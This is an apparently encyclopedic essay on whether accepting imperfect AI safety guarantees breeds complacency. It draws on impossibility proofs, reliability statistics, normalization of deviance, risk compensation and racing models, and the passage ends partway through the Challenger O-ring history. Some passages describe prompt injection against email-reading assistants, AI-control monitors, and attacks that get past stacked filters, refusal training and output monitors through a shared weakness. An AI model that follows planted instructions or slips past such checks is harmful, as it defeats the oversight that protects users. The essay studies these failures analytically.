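# Complacency and normalized risk from accepting imperfect AI safety guarantees

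## What it means to accept an imperfect safety guarantee

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems would like to guarantee that a system will never do certain things, such as leak a password or run a destructive command. For some of these guarantees, computer scientists have proved an impossibility result, meaning that no method can deliver the guarantee in every case. Others are impossible only in practice, because the checking would take too long or because nobody knows how to write the requirement down. Developers often accept that some failures will remain and design around them. One such failure is prompt injection, in which an AI system mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction and follows it.

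Critics suspect that accepting an imperfect safety guarantee leads to complacency, meaning less vigilance or effort than the known risk warrants. Whether they are right depends mostly on how organizations behave, but the question starts from a mathematical claim that is narrower than it sounds.

### What an impossibility result rules out

Many of the proofs about AI rest on Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioral property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. Whether a program will ever delete a file is a behavioral property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which a search can determine.

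*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) shows that no verifier can read the code of any AI system and always judge correctly whether it is aligned. If such a verifier existed, an adversary could build a system that contains a copy of it, runs it on the system's own code, and does the opposite of the verdict. The system would produce a forbidden output if judged aligned and behave perfectly if judged misaligned, so the verifier would be wrong either way.

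The word "any" is important because engineers can still prove things about one particular program, or about a family of programs they designed with proof in mind. They can also write a checker that is right whenever it answers but sometimes gives no answer.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) applies the same reasoning to a setting close to current practice, in which an AI assistant writes small programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. If the rule is "never open the safe", watching a program for long enough will expose any violation, but no finite amount of evidence is enough to clear every safe program. One of his examples searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. That program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an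 open question when he wrote. A test run of a million steps finds no violation, but it doesn't show that the program is safe.

Not every impossibility result works this way. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts the results that bear on AI into five kinds. Limits of deduction, such as Rice's theorem, rule out certainty about behavior. Limits of induction arise because finite experience fits too many hypotheses. Limits of indistinguishability arise because different inner workings can produce the same outward data. Trade-off results show that some desirable properties conflict, as in the design of voting systems. Intractability results concern computations that are possible in principle but take too many resources to carry out.

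The items on their list vary a good deal in strength. They mark several as unproved and the "uncontrollability of AI" as proved only under degenerate conditions. They point out that the same proof would rule out perfect explicit control over a human being, or over oneself.

### Ways to respond

Someone who takes these results seriously can still do several quite different things, and real systems often combine them.

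Melo and colleagues favor the most direct response, which is to build only what engineers can check. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always finishes, and if its input is L bits long, a tester could in principle try all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs. The question is therefore decidable, but testing every input is impractical. At 300 bits, or roughly 37 characters of plain text, there are already more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe. Their less demanding alternative is to place a judging program after the network and replace any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. The combined system is then guaranteed to satisfy the judge, but it loses some speed and accuracy. They concede that the main difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want.

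Some computing systems already use such restrictions, and Pérez-Acle identifies what each gives up. The eBPF verifier, which checks small extension programs before they run in an operating system's kernel, admits only those it can prove safe and also rejects some safe ones. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, gives every transaction a computation budget so that none can run forever.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, doubts that restriction is enough for the systems people worry about most. A certificate for one fixed system doesn't cover what that system becomes after it rewrites itself, and no algorithm can decide in general whether the certified property will survive the next rewrite. He argues that every containment strategy sacrifices generality, speed of checking or exactness. The two positions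 partly agree, since he grants that a single fixed system can be certifiable at a given moment. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone will be content with AI that stays fixed.

A developer may instead settle for a bound on the probability of harm. Brcic and Yampolskiy think probabilistic guarantees are attainable where certainty is not. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes what such a guarantee would need: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound relative to that model. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that assuming an accurate model of an open and changing environment is already assuming a lot.

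A safety guarantee can come with several conditions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) offers a safety argument for a system that only makes predictions, but the argument covers only misalignment in the predictor itself, not agents that others build on top of it or interactions between several predictors. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares quantitative bounds to the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but concedes that the methods available at the time could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems would behave.

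Accepting an imperfect safety guarantee means deploying a system that will sometimes fail and limiting the harm each failure can do. For example, a monitor can intercept a forbidden operation when the program attempts it. In AI-control protocols, a trusted model audits or rewrites code from an untrusted one. Pérez-Acle classes the resulting guarantees as empirical, not universal. Brcic and Yampolskiy want to keep people in the loop and have a way to undo a system's actions.

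One can also decline to build or deploy the system. In a passage Großmann quotes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction from AI as a real possibility, holds that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone solves the alignment problem. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs a related argument by Roman Yampolskiy, the survey's co-author. He argues that controlling a superintelligence permanently is like building a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more. Unlike an ordinary security failure, an existential one leaves no time for repairs.

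### Accepting a limit and accepting a risk

Rice's theorem gives no reason to prefer any of these responses over the others, and nobody can work out from it how often or how badly a given system will fail. Pérez-Acle states that his theorems describe the worst case and give no probability of harm. In his simulations, about 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe. A test that ran each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones at the longest program length he tried, while a test of 128 steps missed none. He then wrote programs to defeat particular gatekeepers, and every gatekeeper that took a shortcut failed every time on the programs written to defeat it. The theorem is therefore compatible with both a negligible failure rate and certain failure, depending on who writes the programs. He also says that neither figure is an estimate for deployed AI agents.

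The premise that perfect safety is impossible does not on its own show that a system with known failures may go ahead, or that no system may. Either conclusion needs further premises about how likely the failures are, how bad they would be, and who would suffer them. Brcic and Yampolskiy end their survey by asking how much assurance is enough, and the answer does not follow from their theorems.

Accepting a limit means believing something about mathematics or engineering, while accepting a risk means that someone with authority decides to go ahead with a stated residual risk. The *residual risk* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term as the portion of risk remaining after security measures. NIST's *Acceptable Risk* entry ties acceptability to the organization's own appetite and tolerance for risk, so two organizations can face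 the same residual risk and make opposite decisions without either making an error.

Before a US defense program exposes anyone to a known hazard, it must document that the right official has accepted the risk. According to slides in the archive of the National Defense Industrial Association, NDIA (2014), the program manager accepts medium and low risks, someone at the level of program executive officer accepts serious ones, and the component acquisition executive, who is more senior, accepts high ones. A representative of the users must also agree to any serious or high risk. NDIA (2015) explains that this is because the users will face the hazard and the acquisition officials will not. If experience in the field shows that a hazard is worse than people thought, someone must accept the revised risk again, according to the military standard reproduced by AcqNotes, a reference site on defense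 acquisition.

The European Union's Code of Practice for advanced AI models contains a comparable step. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Commitment 4 requires companies that sign to specify criteria for accepting systemic risks and determine whether their model's risks are acceptable before deciding whether to proceed. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, explains that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk but must fix it in advance, so that they cannot loosen it just before a deployment decision. This guards against one kind of self-deception, but it does not give the people exposed to the risk the kind of say that the military's user representative has.

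### The case for accepting residual risk

No industry runs at zero risk. Airlines and nuclear power companies operate under standards that limit the chance of failure but do not eliminate it, and anyone who demands more of AI should explain why AI is different. Großmann, who is skeptical of guarantees, agrees that many applications do not require perfect behavior.

Delay also deprives people of the benefits of a useful system. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that drastic interventions would make matters much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. Their argument about intervention depends heavily on that resemblance, and they present the essay as the statement of a worldview, without replying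 to opponents point by point. Großmann worries instead that waiting for a solution to alignment, which may never come, could hold up protective measures that society already needs. This concern is a reason to prepare for failures, but it falls well short of justifying deployment.

Being open about limits can also improve design. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that engineers should read each impossibility result as a specification. It cites as a precedent Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can satisfy a certain short list of reasonable conditions. Economists first took the theorem as bad news and later used it to choose deliberately which condition to relax. Pérez-Acle gives the example that no evidence can certify in general that a program "never" does something, but a finite record can certify that it "publishes a signed attestation before acting". A rule-writer who knows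 this can often rephrase the requirement so that compliance can be checked.

These arguments are strongest when people can measure failures and recover from them. They weaken as failures become irreversible, the case Yampolskiy focuses on. They also need care when AI is used at scale, because rare failures add up across millions of uses. Much of the disagreement over acceptance is about which kind of failure AI will produce.

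### The alleged costs

A critic can accept the whole case above and still object to how accepting an imperfect guarantee affects people afterwards. The first objection is that known failures come to seem normal. Whether they do depends largely on how an organization interprets a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by luck. Engineers may treat it as a warning or as one more occasion on which nothing went wrong.

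The second is mitigation theater, a safeguard that shows concern or satisfies a process but does little to reduce the risk. If everyone agrees that no safeguard is perfect, a weak one becomes harder to criticize because its failures look like the failures everyone expected.

Acceptance may also weaken the pressure to pause or restrict AI. Once a failure is accepted as part of the product, a person who wants to stop deployment can't just point to it, but has to show that it is worse than the failures already tolerated. Defenders of imperfect guarantees fairly reply that critics can hold a company to a written threshold, but not to an unattainable standard of perfection.

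All three complaints are much weaker against risk acceptance of the military kind, where the risk is stated and someone signs for it. They properly apply to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan, studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, called normalization of deviance: the process by which an organization comes to treat a departure from its own standard as normal. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, stress that it "does not require villains". They contrast it with the "amoral calculator", the manager who knowingly weighs a violation against its benefits and goes ahead. In normalization, nobody weighs the violation. Competent people follow procedure, each uneventful outcome makes the next approval easier, and the standard shifts without anyone deciding to change it.

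Accepted risk can turn into normalized risk in practice. Suppose managers formally accept a system that fails once in a thousand uses. A year later it fails twice in a thousand, but no one has been harmed, and work continues under the original approval even though nobody decided to accept the higher rate. The military rule that revised risks must be accepted again exists for this situation, and it is useful to ask any AI developer whether it has an equivalent rule and has ever used it.

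Such drift is harder to detect than to describe. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that what they see in AI companies fits both normalization and organizations learning under difficult conditions, and they write that "consistency is not proof". The available evidence is uneven. Formal theory can show, under its assumptions, how small tolerances accumulate. Accident investigations trace the process in detail, but only in organizations that ended in disaster, so comparisons with industries that kept their standards are also needed. Experiments can isolate how a near miss or a partial safeguard affects judgment, but usually in people with little at stake. Benchmark studies test whether the scores given to safety measures reflect what those measures do. Company policies record what developers promised and later changed. Records from deployed systems are the most direct evidence, but the companies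 with the most to lose from the answer often hold them.

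## Theory: how accepted failures add up and standards shift

Nobody can judge whether a failure rate of one in a million is cautious without knowing how often people will use the system. The rate may also change after a developer accepts it, because developers update systems, users find new uses for them, and reviewers change what they tolerate. A few small models show how accepted failures can add up and how standards can shift. The algebra is simple, and nearly all the disagreement is about whether the assumptions fit real organizations.

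### Exposure

Let p be the chance that a single use fails, and n the number of uses. If p stays constant and uses fail independently, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. When p is one in a million, a million uses give a 63% chance of at least one failure, and ten million uses make a failure practically certain.

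The expected number of failures is the number of uses times the failure rate (n × p), so a developer can improve a product and still cause more failures. If the failure rate halves while use grows tenfold, the expected number of failures increases fivefold.

Even very rare failures can add up to a substantial risk when many copies of a system are in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the rule that a critical system on an airliner should suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For each such system, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. They also cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years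 of running. A tester would almost never encounter a particular one of those faults, but customers running 5,000 copies would together encounter it about once a year.

The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent, but the expected number of failures is the same either way. If one bad update breaks every copy on the same day, failures cluster, and a year with no failures is more likely than the formula gives. But clustered failures can be harder to handle. A hospital or bank that can absorb one failure a week may not be able to absorb fifty in an hour.

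A constant p is a more doubtful assumption. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the same formula for flight software and note that a rate that varies over time would be even harder to estimate. With AI systems, the rate also depends on who supplies the input, as it did for Pérez-Acle's gatekeepers. An attacker who finds a prompt injection that works can keep using it, and a failure rate averaged over ordinary users does not reflect this.

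Expected harm also depends on how severe the failures are. If s is the average harm per failure, the expected harm is n × p × s, and s can rise with a system's capability while p stays the same. Suppose an assistant follows a planted instruction in one email out of 100,000. While it can only draft replies, someone will probably notice the odd draft and delete it. Once it can send money, the same failure could cause a financial loss, but a company that tracks only the failure rate will see no change.

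Defenders of deployment can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that benefits also grow with use. Ten times the use at half the failure rate brings roughly ten times the benefit for five times the harm, so each user is better off than before. This answer doesn't work for a failure that would harm everyone at once, because the chance that it ever happens is then what matters. If p stays constant, that chance approaches certainty, and keeping it low indefinitely requires continually lowering p.

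### What a clean record proves

Developers rarely know p. They have run some number of trials without a failure, and they want to infer from this that p is small.

The standard method is to find the failure rate p at which n trials would produce no failures only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this value of p the 95% upper bound. A thousand trials without a failure give a bound of 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million.

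The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when *Challenger* took off in January 1986. Even after those flights, the upper bound on the risk was about 12%, so the flight record alone couldn't rule out a disaster on one flight in nine. A perfectly safe vehicle would have had the same record, so the 12% isn't an estimate of the actual risk. Engineers also had other evidence, some of it more worrying than the record. According to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a course page on safety research, the rocket seals that later failed had been damaged on 14 of the 24 flights.

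Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer should believe. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge and a program has run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is t<sub>0</sub>/(t<sub>0</sub> + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of lasting another thousand is therefore 50%, and reaching the same chance for a billion hours would require a billion hours without failure first. An observer who has good reasons for confidence before testing can justify more confidence afterward. But if the target is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, nearly all the confidence has to come from those earlier reasons.

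Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Running 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years, and few projects could afford more than ten copies.

They then consider whether programmers could reach the target faster by fixing bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after programmers had removed one bug and under 0.08% after they had removed six. On the same trend, they would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The worst faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it achieves less. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in tests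 of a command-and-control system: between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Redundancy can add much less reliability than it would if failures were independent. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program shared failures far more often than they would have if they had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Testing can't establish independence either, because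 shared failures in a very reliable system are too rare to see. Butler and Finelli give a case in which a hundred years of testing would probably reveal none, even though the system was hundreds of times less reliable than independence would imply.

This applies to AI products that stack several safeguards. If an input filter, a model trained to refuse and an output monitor each miss 1% of attacks, and their failures are independent, only one attack in a million will get past all three. But if one attack in a thousand exploits a weakness they share, at least one in a thousand will get through. Three layers are still much better than one, though a developer can't work out how much better by multiplying the miss rates.

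AI developers have an advantage over the builders of flight computers because they can run very many copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli consider a similar case. If a system received only one input a day in service and engineers could test ten a second, the required test would shrink to about 1.3 years. They set such systems aside because their subject was real-time control, and they warn that someone also has to decide whether each output was right. With a language model, this check can be the slow part, since an expert may need an hour to recognize subtly bad advice or code. The test inputs must also resemble the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

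All these calculations assume the system stays the same from one trial to the next, which is no longer true after an update. Most models of bug-fixing assume repairs are perfect on average, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on how much worse it may be. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without failure.

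Suppose a developer releases five versions of a model and runs 1,000 trials on each without a failure. Pooling the trials gives an upper bound of 0.06% on the failure rate, while counting only the current version's trials gives 0.3%. Which figure is nearer the truth depends on how much each update changes. The version due next month has no record yet. Littlewood and Strigini accept that an old record can support a new product when the change is small and engineers understand how the parts interact. Retraining a neural network does not fit those conditions well, because it can alter behavior that nobody meant to change.

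A company might instead argue from the record of its methods that the process behind ten safe releases will produce an eleventh. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for this case, in which an observer who knows only that n out of n attempts succeeded should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, which is good enough for many purposes but not for a system whose failure would be a catastrophe.

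Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic about measurement. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he agrees that this is unlikely to be practical every time. He also argues that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli's argument concerns extremely low failure rates, but ordinary testing works well enough for rates of one in a thousand, or even one in a hundred thousand, if the inputs are realistic.

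Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, as Littlewood and Strigini report them, forbade anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a safer plant had to add separate mechanisms. The certification guidelines for airliner software set no numerical requirement, on the grounds that no available method could verify a very low rate of software errors, and gave guidance on good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini call this certification by "some other, insufficient method". They object that nobody could know whether the software met such a low error rate, though good practice may have achieved it. Both industries accepted that very high reliability could not be proved, but only the nuclear rule stopped designers from claiming it anyway.

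### How a limit moves

Suppose a review board meets whenever engineers find an anomaly, such as a worn part or an unexpected output. The original design set a limit, L<sub>0</sub>, but the board compares each new anomaly with the last one it accepted, and approves it if it is no more than 10% worse. If every anomaly is as bad as the board will allow, the working limit after k rounds is L<sub>0</sub> × 1.1<sup>k</sup>. After twelve rounds it is 3.1 times the original, although no member ever voted to triple it and each could defend every vote by pointing to the one before. A board that allowed only 5% each time would take 23 rounds to reach about the same limit.

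On paper, this is easy to prevent. If the board meets four times a year and resets the limit to its original value every January, the limit never rises more than 46% above that value. If the board tightens the limit by 10% as often as it loosens it by 10%, the limit slowly falls, because 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. And if anomalies stop getting worse, the board has nothing further to approve. Compounding explains how small steps become a large change, but not why the steps should all go in one direction.

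In 1997, Jens Rasmussen, a Danish pioneer of safety research, proposed a reason why organizations drift toward accidents. *Rasmussen and practical drift* describes his model, in which an organization moves within three boundaries. Beyond the first it fails economically, beyond the second the staff have too much work, and beyond the third accidents happen. Managers under competitive pressure move away from the economic boundary, and workers looking for easier ways to do the job move away from the workload boundary. Both movements tend to carry the organization toward the safety boundary. He called this a "systemic migration of organizational behavior toward accident".

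People find out quickly when they cross the budget or workload boundary. A manager sees an overrun in the monthly accounts, and a worker knows by evening that the day was too long. The safety boundary is harder to locate because it is blurred and shifts as equipment and surroundings change, and accidents are so rare that people have few chances to learn where it is. The organization therefore corrects quickly for overspending and overwork, but hardly at all for growing safety risks.

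Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, called this process "drift into failure". Workers adapt procedures that don't quite fit the job, the adaptation works, and it becomes the usual way of doing things. This happens in small steps and may go on for years. Drift is unplanned, unlike the tactic of breaking an unpopular change into pieces too small for opponents to resist.

Drift also makes a clean record misleading. Suppose the review board's engineers complete 100 uneventful operations at each of twelve successive limits. The 3/n rule gives a bound of 0.25% for all 1,200 successes, but only 100 of them happened at the current limit, and the bound for those is 3%. If risk rises with the limit, the other 1,100 came from a safer system than the one now running. The organization will grow more confident as successes accumulate, even though most of its evidence is out of date.

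Dekker himself makes one of the best objections to reading too much into drift: "Maintaining safety outcomes may be preceded by as many procedural deviations as accidents are." An investigator who works backward from an accident will find broken rules, but might have found just as many in a company that never had one. Erik Hollnagel, also a safety researcher, goes further and thinks variation in how people work is normally a "drift to success", in which they gradually learn to handle what the procedures left out.

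*Rasmussen and practical drift* answers that drift includes changes in people's priorities and perception of risk, not only broken procedures. That is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the priorities of almost any organization change over ten years. A proper test would need to measure the distance to the safety boundary at intervals, before any accident. Rasmussen's diagram shows this distance but includes no method for measuring it.

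The movement can also be sudden. In tightly coupled systems, where trouble in one part quickly spreads to others, an organization can use up its remaining slack all at once and jump toward the boundary, which people watching for slow erosion could miss. In other organizations, drift may never get far because experienced staff object, a safety department has the power to refuse, or a regulator holds everyone to a limit that the organization can't change.

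### When a safeguard invites more risk

Safeguards added in response to failures can lead people to take more risks, an effect called risk compensation. If a safeguard removes a fraction E of the risk from an activity, and people then do X times as much of it, the remaining risk is (1 − E) × X times the original. *Benefit of COVID-19 vaccination accounting for potential risk compensation* bases its analysis on this relation, with E as vaccine efficacy and X as the factor by which vaccinated people's exposure increases. A safeguard that cuts failures by 80% leaves a fifth of the risk, so a fivefold increase in the activity returns the risk to its original level.

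The break-even point is X = 1/(1 − E), so weak safeguards are much easier to cancel out than strong ones. If a filter stops half of all attacks, doubling exposure cancels its benefit. If it stops 99%, exposure has to grow a hundredfold to do the same.

Risk compensation involves the same arithmetic as halving a failure rate while use grows tenfold, but it also means that the safeguard itself caused people to take more risk. A product may attract ten times as many users for reasons unrelated to its safeguards, so showing risk compensation requires working out what people would have done without the safeguard.

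The best-known argument for a large effect comes from the economist Sam Peltzman. Drivers trade some safety for speed. Seat belts and padded dashboards make crashes less harmful, so going fast sacrifices less safety, and some drivers will go faster. Engineering studies had implied that US highway deaths would be 20% higher without mandatory safety devices. In his 1975 paper, *The effects of automobile safety regulation*, Peltzman concluded that drivers' responses had offset this benefit almost completely. He found that fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents.

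A complete offset is less surprising when the safeguard has a modest effect. If deaths would be 20% higher without the devices, a 20% increase in risk-taking is enough to cancel their benefit.

Other researchers disputed the finding. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, changed Peltzman's model to distinguish deaths involving cars from those involving motorcycles, and dropped indirect measures he thought were distorting. The results then indicated that regulation had saved lives. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it.

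In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls the paper "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He maintains that his critics accept the basic theory and argue only about the size of the response in particular cases. That seems right, and it is a smaller claim than people usually attribute to him. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* compares the theory to the law of demand. When something gets cheaper, people buy more of it, but they don't necessarily spend more in total. Similarly, people should take more risks when risk-taking becomes less dangerous, but total harm may still fall.

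The stronger hypothesis of risk homeostasis holds that people act to restore the level of perceived risk they prefer. Unlike ordinary risk compensation, it would give a reason to expect people to fully offset the benefit of a safety measure, at least where they perceive the risk correctly. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* warns against confusing the two hypotheses, and found compensation "at best partial".

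People offset a safeguard by taking more risk only if they notice it, gain something from the extra risk, and are free to take it. If a machine runs at a fixed speed, for example, its operator can't respond to a new guard by running it faster. The size of the offset also depends on how widely the change in behavior spreads. *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* reviews models of circumcision, which partly protects men against HIV. The benefit to the population hardly changed when only circumcised men and their partners took more risks, but it shrank substantially when all adults did, including those the procedure did not protect.

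Customers of one well-defended AI product may hand it more sensitive tasks, which is a limited effect and perhaps a sensible choice. It would be worse if people heard that researchers had made progress on prompt injection and started to trust every agent more, including those without the new defense.

### Racing

A driver who speeds up gets home earlier, but a company that takes more risk may also beat a rival, and the rival may respond by taking more risk too.

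In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much teams mind losing. It is 0 if they don't care who succeeds and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

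In the simplest case, none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than having a rival win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

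With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams an 80% chance. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance to zero. The chance is zero whenever μ is at least e × n, which happens when skill matters much more than cutting corners, or when there are few teams and little enmity between them.

Information about capabilities raises the risk. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or its rival's as well. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risk, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has reason to hurry. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, a larger field makes a weak and reckless winner less likely.

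Every team in this model knows the exact risk and takes it anyway, so low safety effort in a competitive industry doesn't prove that people have stopped noticing the danger. Competitive pressure could also explain it, and the two causes call for different remedies. Reminders of the risk may help people who have become complacent, but not teams that already know the risk and would fall behind if they slowed down alone. Those teams need an agreement, a merger or a regulator.

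The model depends on safety work slowing every team down at the same rate. If customers refuse to buy an agent that leaks their data, safety work helps a company win, and the incentive to cut it weakens or disappears. The model also has only one prize and one decision, so no team can have a small accident, lose business and become more careful. Real AI companies release many products and do get such warnings, though the warnings may be too small to matter.

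*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines what happens when the technology itself becomes safer, which *Racing to the Precipice* doesn't cover. In it, two rival states each gradually learn more about a risky technology. In each period, each state chooses whether to wait, deploy a modest version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster hurts both states and is worse for each than losing.

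Making the powerful version safer lowers the chance that each deployment ends in disaster, but it may also convince a state that was holding back that the risk is worth taking. In one of Stafford and colleagues' numerical examples, where enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if the risk per attempt is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can wait. Above about 20%, the leader can wait too, and if the other state catches up, both choose the modest version. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from 21% to 16% therefore moves both states from waiting to deploying their most powerful version at every stage, and the total chance of disaster rises.

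The effect reverses once both sides are racing as fast as they can. Neither can become less cautious, so every further safety improvement reduces the total risk. Small improvements are dangerous only when they lead a side that is holding back to race, and a big enough improvement helps in either case. Greater enmity never reduces the danger in this model, but it makes a given safety improvement more likely to help, because bitter enemies are more likely to be racing already.

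Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back small advances until they have a large one, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states prefer it, but they do not conclude that safety research is harmful. Their figures also come from the safest equilibrium in each case, the least dangerous pattern of behavior that neither side would want to abandon on its own, and real rivals may fail to reach it.

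Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a tool based on a related model by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two others, in which companies trade safety against performance. In this model, competition can cancel out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. But total risk ends up higher than before only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and one particular formula determines the winner, which Modeling Cooperation calls "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Companies that have already pushed performance as far as is practical have little to gain from taking more risk, so safer technology lowers their risk. Safety research may therefore do the most good among the least careful companies.

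### What the models leave to be measured

Each of these results depends on an assumed quantity that somebody would have to measure. If a company adds a filter that stops 80% of prompt injections, and its customers respond by letting their agents read three times as much untrusted material, the number of successful attacks falls by 40%. If they let their agents read eight times as much, it rises by 60%. Both responses are plausible, and the model can't be used to determine which will happen. The company might be able to tell from its logs, but only if it also had a good estimate of how fast use would have grown without the filter. Even with national figures on road deaths, Peltzman and his critics disagreed about whether the offset was nearly total or slight.

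The rate at which a limit creeps is no easier to estimate. A 10% step is convenient for a worked example, but it isn't based on the decisions of actual review boards. To estimate the real rate, a researcher would need the minutes of many reviews, including those in which an engineer objected and the board kept the old limit.

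## Accident investigations: industries that came to accept known failures

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Investigators asked NASA, the US space agency, for every document it had on the shuttle's booster rockets. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) counts more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents in the National Archives. They show in unusual detail how NASA came to accept a known fault. The minutes of engineering reviews rarely become public unless something has gone badly wrong, and much of what people believe about normalization of deviance comes from this one case.

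### The seals on *Challenger*'s boosters

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the cases, the second as a backup, and putty shielded them from the burning gas. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. NASA also required such systems to be "fail-safe", meaning that the shuttle could still end its mission successfully after a failure. The original standard was therefore an undamaged ring with a working backup behind it.

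Engineers doubted the backup before the shuttle first flew. In a 1977 test, pressure opened the joint slightly, although Thiokol had predicted the joint would close. The gap could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected in memos, one of which called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the gap would cause significant problems. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the backup might not work and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. The joint now broke the fail-safe rule, so NASA approved a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers later testified that they had still expected the backup to work in all but the worst cases.

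Meanwhile, hot gas had begun to damage the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found one that had eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches, but nobody raised it at the readiness review for the next flight. Two more rings came back eroded in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and pointed out that a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had held its seal in the laboratory, a margin of about 5%. NASA approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion", which moved the limit from zero to 0.090 inches.

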